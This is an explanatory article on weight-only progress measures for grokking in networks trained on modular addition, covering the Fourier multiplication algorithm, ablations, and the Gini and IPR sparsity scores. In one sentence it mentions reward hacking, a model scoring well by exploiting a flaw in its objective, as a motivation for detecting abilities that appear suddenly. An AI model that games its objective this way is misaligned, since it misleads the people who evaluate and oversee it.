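# Weight-only progress measures for grokking in modular arithmetic networks

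## What is grokking, and what counts as a weight-only measure of it?

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them step by step until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Usually, the network also improves on examples outside that set during the same period. In grokking, the network answers its training examples correctly early on but fails nearly all the others for thousands of steps. It then starts getting those right within a fairly short time, even though the data and training procedure have not changed.

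The weights change between memorization and generalization, and researchers have looked for quantities in them that predict generalization or at least change along with it. Much of this work uses networks that add numbers modulo a prime, because people understand in detail what the trained network computes for that task.

### The task and its discovery

Modular addition means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after division by P. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. With P = 113, the value in the best-known experiments, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. The experimenter randomly selects 30% of them, about 3,830, for training and keeps the other 8,940 or so for testing.

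The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its digits or size, so before training 7 is no closer to 8 than to 90. It could therefore answer every training pair correctly by memorizing all 3,830 answers, but it would then get about one test pair in 113 right, by chance.

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards discovered grokking by accident at OpenAI while studying how many sums a language model needs to see before it can add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), their models only memorized the sums at first, but learned to add after the two mistakenly left some runs going for days. Power, Burda and colleagues published and named the finding in *Grokking* (2022). The word comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means understanding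 something so deeply that one merges with it, according to Communications of the ACM.

In their most striking run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The delay grows sharply with less training data. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, when about 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

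Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers of neurons. Modular addition is useful for studying progress measures because researchers know how the trained network solves it and can check a proposed measure against that solution.

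### The standard network

The reference point for much later work is the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained on addition modulo 113 and then took apart. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, shrunk to a single layer. Its input has three positions, "a b =", and the data pass through its matrices in this order:

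1. The embedding matrix W_E (128 × 113) has one column for each number. Looking up a and b gives two vectors of 128 numbers each. A small matrix W_pos adds a vector that marks the position.
2. Four attention heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=", where the network gives its answer. In each head, W_Q and W_K determine how much to take from which position, while W_V and W_O determine what the head takes and what it writes.
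3. W_in (512 × 128) turns the vector at "=" into the inputs of 512 neurons. Each neuron passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This block of neurons is the MLP (multilayer perceptron).
4. W_out (128 × 512) maps the neurons' outputs back to a vector of 128 numbers.
5. The unembedding matrix W_U (113 × 128) turns that vector into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer.

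The vector from step 2 can also skip the neurons through a side path, but cutting that path left accuracy unchanged. Nanda and colleagues therefore multiply the last two matrices together and study the product, W_L = W_U W_out, called the neuron-logit map, which leads directly from neurons to answer scores. The network has about 227,000 weights, nearly sixty for every training pair, so it has ample room to memorize.

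The loss, the number that training is meant to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer, averaged over pairs. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs with the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here was a single step because each step used all the training pairs.

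They ran this from five random starting points. In all five runs, training loss fell quickly and memorization was complete by around epoch 1,400, while test loss was still high. Test accuracy reached nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs, though the exact time varied between runs. When researchers need a single time for grokking, they use the grokking onset, which is the first step at which test accuracy reaches a threshold of 90% or 95%.

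The network grokked only when it trained on 30–50% of the pairs. With 60% or more it generalized at once, and with 10% or 20% it memorized the training pairs and was still failing the test after 40,000 epochs. A run that memorizes and never generalizes is a good negative control, because a signal that also appears in such a run cannot be specific to grokking.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW the update of a weight w is

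$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\lambda w - \alpha u,$$

where α is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and u the step that the optimizer derives from the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). At the settings above, αλ is 0.001, so each step takes away a thousandth of the weight. A weight that the gradient does nothing to sustain falls to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps and to less than a twenty-thousandth in 10,000. This is strong decay: the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common setting for λ, a hundredth of the value here.

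AdamW keeps the decay term outside u, whereas the older practice was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss. The two methods are equivalent for plain gradient descent, but *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so it also rescales the contribution of a penalty in the loss.

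Google's PAIR group trained over a thousand small models on a simpler task with strings of 1s and 0s to see how the strength of weight decay affects training. Increasing it pushed models that had memorized towards generalizing. With more still, training and test loss fell together, and with too much the models learned nothing. Power and colleagues' network grokked division with no weight decay when given a million steps, but the one-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization (a rule that discourages complicated solutions). Weight decay therefore strongly influences grokking but is not part of its definition.

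### Waves in a list of 113 numbers

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take a list of 113 numbers x₀, x₁, …, x₁₁₂. However irregular it is, there is exactly one way to write it as

$$x_n = c + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\left[a_k \cos\frac{2\pi k n}{113} + b_k \sin\frac{2\pi k n}{113}\right].$$

The wave with frequency k completes k full cycles over the list. Frequencies stop at 56 because, at whole-number positions, a wave of frequency 113 − k has the same values as one of frequency k, up to sign. The transform therefore produces one constant and 56 pairs of coefficients, 113 numbers in all, from which the original list can always be rebuilt. The strength of frequency k is √(a_k² + b_k²). A pure cosine of frequency 14 has all its strength at k = 14, whereas a list of random numbers has some at every frequency.

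Each row of the embedding matrix is such a list, with one entry for each input number from 0 to 112. One can transform all 128 rows and add up the squared strengths at each frequency. With random starting weights, the total is spread over all 56 frequencies. After grokking, almost all of it is at a few frequencies, because the trained network adds using a few waves. Waves suit the task because they wrap around after 113 steps, as the sums do.

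### Singular values and rank

A matrix takes a vector in and gives a vector out, and the singular value decomposition splits this into separate channels. Any matrix M is a sum

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

in which channel i picks out the part of the input that lies along direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and sends it out along direction uᵢ. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The σᵢ are the singular values. The rank is the number of them that are not zero, at most 113 for the embedding matrix.

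Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero. A matrix with singular values 10, 5 and 0.01 has rank three, but for most purposes it acts along only two directions. Researchers therefore prefer effective rank, a smooth count to which tiny singular values add almost nothing.

These quantities can change independently. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared weights, so the matrix's overall size depends on that total, while its effective rank depends on how the total is divided among the singular values. Halving every weight in the network halves the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) but leaves the effective rank and the pattern of frequencies unchanged.

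### Progress measures

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of a progress measure in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits of an n-bit string is odd or even, and the network has to learn which k bits count. Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then jumps. They found evidence that the jump is not a random search finally succeeding. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. For a simplified network, they also proved that as the strings get longer, training spends nearly all its time at an error of 49% or more, where guessing would give 50%. The weights on the relevant bits grow throughout this period.

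From this they inferred that there must be progress measures, which are single numbers computed from the state of the training process (in practice the weights) that predict how much more training the network needs. One of their examples is the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value.

Nanda and colleagues look for progress measures that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and vary more smoothly than it does. Few proposed measures have met the causal requirement. In a looser sense, a progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually during training and tracks a capability that appears suddenly in test performance, with its timing and causal role left to experiment. Such a quantity can also lag behind the capability. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that the effective rank of the embedding keeps falling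 for tens of thousands of steps after the network has generalized.

A weight-only measure is a progress measure that one computes from the parameters without running the network on any data. Measures differ in what a person must have in hand to compute them:

| What one needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | Weight norm, effective rank |
| The weights and a basis known to suit the task | Fourier sparsity of W_E or W_L |
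| The weights and data to run through the network | Restricted loss, excluded loss |
| Correct answers to held-out questions | Test loss, test accuracy |

The first two rows are both weight-only, but only the Fourier measures require knowledge of the task. Randomly shuffling the 113 columns of W_E leaves the norm and all the singular values unchanged, but it destroys the Fourier structure, which depends on taking the numbers in order from 0 to 112. Looking for that structure also requires knowing that waves over that order matter. The right basis is unknown for most things that networks learn, but for modular addition it carries over from one architecture to another. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), also a preprint, found sparse Fourier embeddings in both grokked transformers and grokked plain MLPs.

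Restricted loss is the loss when one keeps only the network's few key frequencies in its outputs, and excluded loss is the training loss when one removes only those frequencies. Both require running the network. In the main experiments of Nanda and colleagues, both also required training to be finished first, because the key frequencies came from the final network's W_L. Excluded loss can avoid this requirement if one computes it for each of the 56 frequencies separately and takes the maximum. Some measures that seem to concern only weights also require running the network on inputs. For example, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) includes a measure that sets a tenth of the weights to zero and compares the network's outputs before and after.

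*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), another preprint, introduces a weight-only score for how many neurons a layer actually uses, based on the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron with small outgoing weights can have little effect on the answer, whatever it computes. But because the score uses only the size of these weights, it doesn't show what the neurons compute, and the paper confirms it with two measures tied to the computation itself.

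Other measures are worth the trouble because test loss gives no warning of grokking. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, training loss and test loss both stayed flat from about epoch 1,400 to about epoch 9,400. During that time the sum of squared weights fell, and removing the key frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. At epoch 5,000, nobody could have told from test loss whether this network would ever generalize. Test loss also requires a test, which is easy to write for modular addition because there are only 12,769 answers. But Nanda and colleagues were more concerned about abilities that appear abruptly in bigger models and that nobody may have thought to test for, such as reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective.

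Nanda and colleagues found measures that moved before test accuracy did. They had no general account of how far a measure must move before test accuracy jumps, so they could not predict the epoch of the jump and did not claim to.

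## How does the trained network add, and what trace does this leave in its weights?

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds by analyzing its trained weights. The network represents each number as a rotation and adds two numbers by composing their rotations, a procedure they named the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Because the algorithm uses only a few waves, it leaves a specific pattern in the weight matrices, which is why Fourier sparsity and effective rank are worth measuring.

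### Adding by rotation

For a frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/113, and let each number n stand for a rotation by the angle w_k n. At k = 14, one step is 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 100 stands for a rotation of 140.2° and 50 for 70.1°, which add up to 210.3°. The correct answer to 100 + 50 modulo 113 is 37, and 37 steps also end at 210.3°. The angles match because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, so subtracting 113 from a sum never changes the angle.

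The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For each frequency it uses, it goes through four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). There are only 113 possible inputs, so the matrix works as a lookup table, and a table of cosines is no harder to store than any other list of 113 numbers.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If θ_a = w_k a and θ_b = w_k b are the two angles, the identities they use are

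$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

3. The neuron-logit map W_L rotates back by each candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This equals 1 if c is the right answer, because the rotations then cancel, and it is below 1 for every other c.

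4. W_L also adds these cosines up over all the frequencies in use, and the total is the score for c.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 need only matrix multiplication. In step 3, for instance, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each c, so the network can store them as weights. Step 2 is harder, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a matrix can only scale its inputs and add them.

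Attention is the first of two places where the network computes these products. A head's attention weight on the position of a varies as a wave in a and b, and the head multiplies this weight by the value it reads there, which is also a wave. Two of the four heads compute products this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The attention weights of the other two heads vary at frequency 42 with nearly opposite signs, so the variations cancel and together the heads only strengthen the waves from the embedding. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate for it.

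The second place is the neurons. Neurons cut off negative inputs, and doing this to a sum of waves introduces a product. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this work, give an example:

$$\max(0,\; 0.5 + \cos(w a) + \cos(w b)) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos(w a) + 0.695\cos(w b) + 0.43\cos(w a)\cos(w b).$$

Of the 512 neurons, 433 specialize in one frequency, meaning waves of that frequency account for over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output across all input pairs. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the analysis on saved copies of the network and counted 44 such neurons for frequency 14, 93 for 35, 145 for 41, 87 for 42 and 64 for 52. The other 79 neurons are active on nearly every input. Their purpose is unclear, but they help a little, since leaving them out raised the loss from 0.0000002 to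 0.0000011.

The output of a specialized neuron is a weighted sum of a constant, the four waves in a or b alone, and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. W_L combines the neurons so that nearly everything cancels except cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)).

### Why one frequency is not enough

With frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 44.6° come to 356.8°, almost a full turn. For 100 + 50, the wrong answers 29 and 45 score nearly as high as the right answer, 37. An answer off by 16 still scores 0.994.

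Other single frequencies have the same problem. Since 113 is prime, any frequency puts the answers at the same 113 points on the circle in a different order, so the runner-up always scores 0.998. Which answers come second depends on the frequency. At frequency 35, the runners-up are the answers off by 42, and an answer off by 8 scores −0.990. Adding the two waves gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for an answer off by 8.

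Two waves still leave a near-tie. An answer off by 16 also scores 0.96 at frequency 35, so its total is 1.96 out of 2. Frequency 52 breaks the tie because it gives −0.65 at that offset. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, but the formula gives −0.65.) When all five of the network's main frequencies are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, still the one off by 16, scores 2.6.

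When the network converts scores to probabilities, a gap of g between two scores makes the higher-scoring answer e^g times as probable as the other. With a single frequency, the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by only 0.0015 times the height of the wave, so making the right answer a hundred times as probable would take a wave about 3,000 units high. With five frequencies, waves about 2 units high are enough. Higher waves need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes at every step.

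### The pattern to expect in the weights

Suppose that a network uses K frequencies in this way. Write c_k for the list of 113 values cos(w_k·0), …, cos(w_k·112), and s_k for the corresponding list of sines. Steps 3 and 4 then say that the neuron-logit map has the form

$$W_L = \sum_{k} \left( c_k\, u_k^{\top} + s_k\, v_k^{\top} \right),$$

where the sum runs over the K frequencies, and u_k and v_k are lists of 512 numbers that pick out cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) from the neurons.

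W_L should therefore be sparse in frequency, meaning that its Fourier transform over the 113 answers should be nonzero at only K of the 56 frequencies. It should also have low rank, because it is a sum of 2K rank-one matrices, each a column times a row. Its rank is at most 2K, which for K = 5 is 10, compared with a possible 113.

Each frequency needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, because the cosine is the same for n and 113 − n, while the sine distinguishes them. Two directions are enough because a wave of frequency k with any phase is a weighted sum of that cosine and sine. By the same argument, the 128 rows of the embedding matrix should all be weighted sums of the same few waves over the input numbers.

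The count of two directions is specific to modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalizes the Fourier multiplication algorithm to other operations, such as composing permutations, by replacing rotations with matrices that multiply in the same way as the operation's elements combine.

Using few frequencies is a stronger prediction than having low rank. A matrix that uses only K frequencies has rank at most about 2K, but a matrix of rank 10 can have strength at all 56 frequencies. Low rank is therefore consistent with the Fourier algorithm but does not show that a network uses it.

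Both predictions also depend on K being small. One-layer transformers trained with weight decay use few frequencies, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs in earlier work used a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, which for 113 means all 56. The neuron-logit map of such a network would be neither sparse in frequency nor low in rank.

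### What the finished network contains

In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding matrix has appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. By the count above, the matrix should use about twelve directions. The neurons and W_L use five of the six frequencies, called the key frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum say that they do not know why the neurons and W_L do not use 31.

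W_L closely matches the prediction. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency, leaving a residual whose norm was under 0.55% of W_L's. The ten directions therefore account for more than 99.99% of the sum of its squared weights. The match also holds for groups of neurons. For example, in the 44 columns of W_L that belong to the neurons specialized in frequency 14, the only sizeable components are the cosine and sine of that frequency.

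A matrix could have this shape without the neurons supplying the right inputs to it, so they checked the neurons as well. They ran every input pair through the network and projected the neurons' outputs onto each of the ten directions. Each projection was close to a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)), which accounted for between 93% and 98% of its variance. The formula also fits the network's final scores. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient each, explains 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c.

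The key frequencies vary from run to run. Four more networks, trained the same way from other random starting weights, ended up with three or four key frequencies each, and no two runs had the same set. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalized used some version of the algorithm, with two to five key frequencies. The expected rank of W_L therefore ranges from about 4 to about 10. One can predict that a grokked transformer of this type will be sparse and low-rank, but not which frequencies it will use or its exact rank.

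### Does the network depend on these waves?

A pattern in the weights could be a by-product that plays no part in the answers. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring how the loss changes. In the test that bears most directly on the weights, they kept only the part of the neurons' outputs that lies along the ten directions of W_L, and then instead removed only that part.

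| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| For comparison: guess uniformly | 4.73 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing, and removing everything else slightly improves its performance. The network therefore relies on these directions and needs no others.

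The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, even though keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means that the network gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. It matters more that discarding 12,729 of the 12,769 Fourier components of the scores didn't raise the loss. Those components had been adding a little noise.

The same test gave the same result in the four other runs. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

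Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Balcells ran a related test, dropping the contribution of one group of specialized neurons at a time:

| Neurons dropped | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002 |
| Frequency 14 | 0.0002 |
| Frequency 35 | 0.0005 |
| Frequency 41 | 0.0019 |
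| Frequency 42 | 0.0052 |
| Frequency 52 | 0.0244 |

Removing any one group of neurons multiplies the loss by a thousand or more. But even without the neurons for frequency 52, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 98% on average. Four waves are usually enough to pick out the right answer, and the fifth raises its probability further.

These ablations show what the finished network depends on. Finding out when that dependence developed requires repeating them on checkpoints saved during training.

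### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned two of the ablations into progress measures. Both start from the network's scores on all 12,769 pairs. For each answer c, these scores form a 113 × 113 table, with a row for each a and a column for each b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of products, each multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b. The products that matter are the four in the angle-addition identities (cos·cos, sin·sin, sin·cos and cos·sin) at each key frequency, which makes 20 for five key frequencies.

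Restricted loss is the loss computed from only these 20 components of the scores and the constant term, with all other components set to zero. It measures how well the network would do if it used only the Fourier algorithm. A low value means the algorithm already works inside the network, even if other parts make the network's answers wrong.

Excluded loss is instead the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the scores. It measures how well the network can answer those pairs without the Fourier algorithm. The loss should barely rise if the network has only memorized the pairs, but should be high if it relies on the algorithm. The test pairs would reveal little, because a memorizing network already fails on them.

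In his interview with Filan, Nanda described both measures slightly differently, as keeping or deleting the ten directions cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). The difference is small in the finished network. In any combination of these directions, the cos·cos and sin·sin coefficients at each frequency are equal and opposite, and the measured values at frequency 14 are close to that, at 44.6 and −43.6.

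Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorized answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, so that removing five frequencies does little damage to them. Nanda told Filan that this is not entirely obvious, because memorization might also use the key frequencies, but that it is probably fine in practice. Balcells supports this view with a version of restricted loss that was identical throughout training whether computed on the training pairs alone or on all pairs. If the key frequencies had also stored memorized answers, this loss should have been lower on the training pairs.

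Excluded loss also depends partly on the test pairs because, as Nanda and Lieberum point out, their version fits the waves to the network's scores on all pairs. This requires running the network on the test pairs but doesn't use their correct answers.

### The three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues computed both measures throughout the main run and divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
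|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During memorization, excluded loss falls together with training loss. The network learns its 3,830 training pairs and can answer them just as well without the key frequencies.

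The second phase is named after the circuit, a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation, which here is the Fourier algorithm. Training loss stays low throughout, but excluded loss climbs, so the network is relying less on memorized answers and more on the waves to answer the same training pairs. Test loss does not reflect this shift, because what remains of the memorized solution produces confident wrong answers on unseen pairs, and these outweigh the growing circuit's contribution. The sum of squared weights falls during this phase, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives the change.

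The circuit also seems to form from the output backwards. Balcells found that the waves in a + b begin to explain more of the scores before they begin to explain more of the neurons' outputs. Nanda conjectures that this happens because a good W_L can extract something useful even from nearly random neurons, but a random W_L gives training no useful signal for improving the neurons.

During cleanup, the network loses the memorized solution and test loss drops. The Fourier sparsity of W_E and W_L rises sharply in this phase, and the sum of squared weights falls more steeply. Restricted loss, the loss from the key frequencies alone, had begun to fall thousands of epochs earlier, so most of what the network needed to generalize already existed while test loss was still flat. Balcells found that test loss during the jump was 10,000 to 100,000 times as high as restricted loss.

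The circuit is still improving during cleanup, since restricted loss keeps falling a long way. Nanda's summary to Filan, that "the correct solution was there all along" and cleanup uncovered it, is therefore a little too strong, and he acknowledged that the line between circuit formation and cleanup is not perfectly clean. He was also unsure whether training shrinks the weights that did the memorizing while it builds the circuit elsewhere, or converts them into parts of the circuit.

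The other four runs went through the same phases, although circuit formation and cleanup came at different epochs. In a run without weight decay, which never generalized, excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently never began to form. In the grokking runs, by contrast, the circuit was forming for thousands of epochs before it had any visible effect on test loss.

### Measuring without the finished network

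These results depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) from the final W_L and then measured how much the network already relied on them at epoch 3,000. Somebody watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known these frequencies, and could not have taken them from an earlier run, since each run settles on its own.

One version of excluded loss avoids this. Let E_k be the training loss after one removes only frequency k from the scores. One computes E_k for every k from 1 to 56 and takes the largest:

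$$E_{\max} = \max_{1 \le k \le 56} E_k.$$

While the network only memorizes, removing any one frequency does little, so E_max stays close to the training loss. Once the network begins to rely on any frequency, removing that frequency raises the loss, so E_max rises. Nanda and colleagues report in a footnote that the curves for this version look broadly similar to the originals, but do not show them. Balcells plotted E_k for each of the five key frequencies. All five curves began to rise almost as soon as memorization ended, around epoch 1,400, while test loss stayed flat until about epoch 9,000.

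The same approach doesn't work for restricted loss. A network that keeps only one frequency has near-ties like the one between 37 and 45, so its loss could stay high even after the circuit has formed.

Computing E_max still requires knowing that the network will use waves, though not which ones.

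## How is Fourier sparsity measured, and when does it rise?

Computing E_max requires running the network on thousands of pairs at every checkpoint. A Fourier sparsity score needs only a weight matrix, and it summarizes the matrix's pattern of frequencies as a number that can be plotted over training. Work on grokking mostly uses the Gini coefficient, which describes a whole matrix, and the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which describes a single neuron.

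### The Gini coefficient

For the embedding matrix of the standard network, the calculation has three steps:

1. Apply the discrete Fourier transform to each of the 128 rows of W_E, over the input numbers 0 to 112. Row r then has a pair of coefficients, a and b, at each frequency k from 1 to 56.
2. Combine the rows at each frequency into one norm:

$$S_k = \sqrt{\sum_{r=1}^{128}\left(a_{k,r}^2 + b_{k,r}^2\right)}.$$

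3. Compute the Gini coefficient of the 56 norms.

For W_L, the transform runs over the 113 possible answers instead, and the sum in step 2 runs over the 512 neurons.

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally people share a country's income. Here frequencies take the place of people and norms take the place of incomes. Nanda and colleagues cite Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2009) for it. Sort the N values from smallest to largest, S₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍N₎, and write T for their total. Then

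$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_{(i)}}{T}\cdot\frac{N - i + \tfrac12}{N}.$$

The first fraction is value i's share of the total. The second is a multiplier that falls from nearly 1 for the smallest value to nearly 0 for the largest. If the small values make up much of the total, the sum is large and G is low.

When all 56 norms are equal, every share is 1/56 and the multipliers add up to 28, so G = 1 − 2 × 28/56 = 0. With five equal norms and 51 zeros, only the five largest values contribute. Each has a share of 1/5, and their multipliers add up to (4.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/56 = 12.5/56. Then

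$$G = 1 - 2\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac{12.5}{56} = 1 - \frac{5}{56} \approx 0.91.$$

If K of the 56 norms are equal and the rest are zero, the score is 1 − K/56. A single frequency gives the highest possible score, 0.98. Making the K norms unequal raises the score, so a score below 1 − K/56 means that more than K frequencies have nonzero norms.

A random embedding has a Gini coefficient of about 0.025 rather than 0. Each of the 56 norms is computed from 256 random coefficients, so the norms differ from one another by about 4%.

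### Norms and squared norms

Some researchers apply the same formula to the squared norms. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026, preprint) does this for the embedding matrix after removing the constant term. Squaring exaggerates the differences between frequencies, so it raises the score.

Suppose that five of 56 frequencies have the same norm, and the other 51 all have the same smaller norm. The Gini coefficient is then the five frequencies' share of the sum of all 56 norms, minus 5/56.

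| Norm of each of the five, relative to each of the rest | Their share of the total squared norm | Gini of the norms | Gini of the squared norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 47% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 91% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 30 times | 99% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The rest are zero | 100% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

At a ratio of 10, the same matrix can have a Gini value of 0.41 or 0.82 depending on the convention, so Gini values from different studies are comparable only if both studies computed them from the same quantity.

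The choice between norms and squared norms also affects when the score seems to rise in the same run. If the ratio grows gradually during training, the Gini of the squared norms has covered most of its range by the time the ratio reaches 10, while the Gini of the norms is still less than halfway through its range.

The modulus also affects the score, but less. With P = 53 there are only 26 frequencies, so three equal frequencies score 1 − 3/26 = 0.88, compared with 0.95 for P = 113.

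### The inverse participation ratio

The IPR comes from physics, where it measures how localized a wave is. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, applied it to grokking, and Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used it to score individual neurons. Later work such as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) credits Doshi and colleagues with adopting it as a progress measure, although Doshi and colleagues cite Gromov.

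Both papers study a network with two weight layers and no separate embedding, trained on addition modulo 97. In the version of Doshi and colleagues, it has 500 hidden neurons, which square their input instead of cutting off negative values. Each neuron has a list of 97 weights for the first number, another for the second number and a third for the 97 possible answers. To score one list, transform it and compute

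$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_{\nu} |\tilde{x}_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_{\nu} |\tilde{x}_\nu|^2\right)^2},$$

where x̃_ν is the Fourier coefficient at frequency ν, and ν runs over all 97 frequencies from 0 to 96. In other words, scale the magnitudes so that their squares add up to 1, and then add up their fourth powers. The average over a neuron's three lists is its IPR, and the average over all neurons is a score for the network.

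A neuron tuned to a single frequency scores 1/2 because the transform splits its wave equally between frequencies k and 97 − k, which are the same wave up to sign. Each holds half of the total squared magnitude, and (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Similarly, a neuron that mixes K frequencies equally scores 1/(2K). An even spread over all 97 coefficients scores 1/97, or about 0.01, and a list of random weights scores about 0.02.

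Only a constant list scores 1, because frequency 0 has no partner. Merging each pair of partners before computing the score would make a pure wave score 1 also. As with the Gini coefficient, readers need to know which convention was used before comparing scores.

IPR and the Gini coefficient can rank two networks in opposite order. Gromov found an exact formula for weights that solve modular addition in his network. In this solution, each neuron carries one frequency, but together the neurons use all frequencies about equally. Each neuron therefore has an IPR of 1/2, while the Gini coefficient of the whole input matrix is close to 0. In the standard transformer, a row of W_E can carry several frequencies. If every row mixed the same six equally, each row would have an IPR of only 1/12, but the whole matrix would have a Gini coefficient of 0.89.

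Doshi and colleagues also tested how a neuron's IPR relates to its role. They trained a network on half of the table, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without regularization, the network reproduced the wrong answers and still got nearly all the test pairs right. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low.

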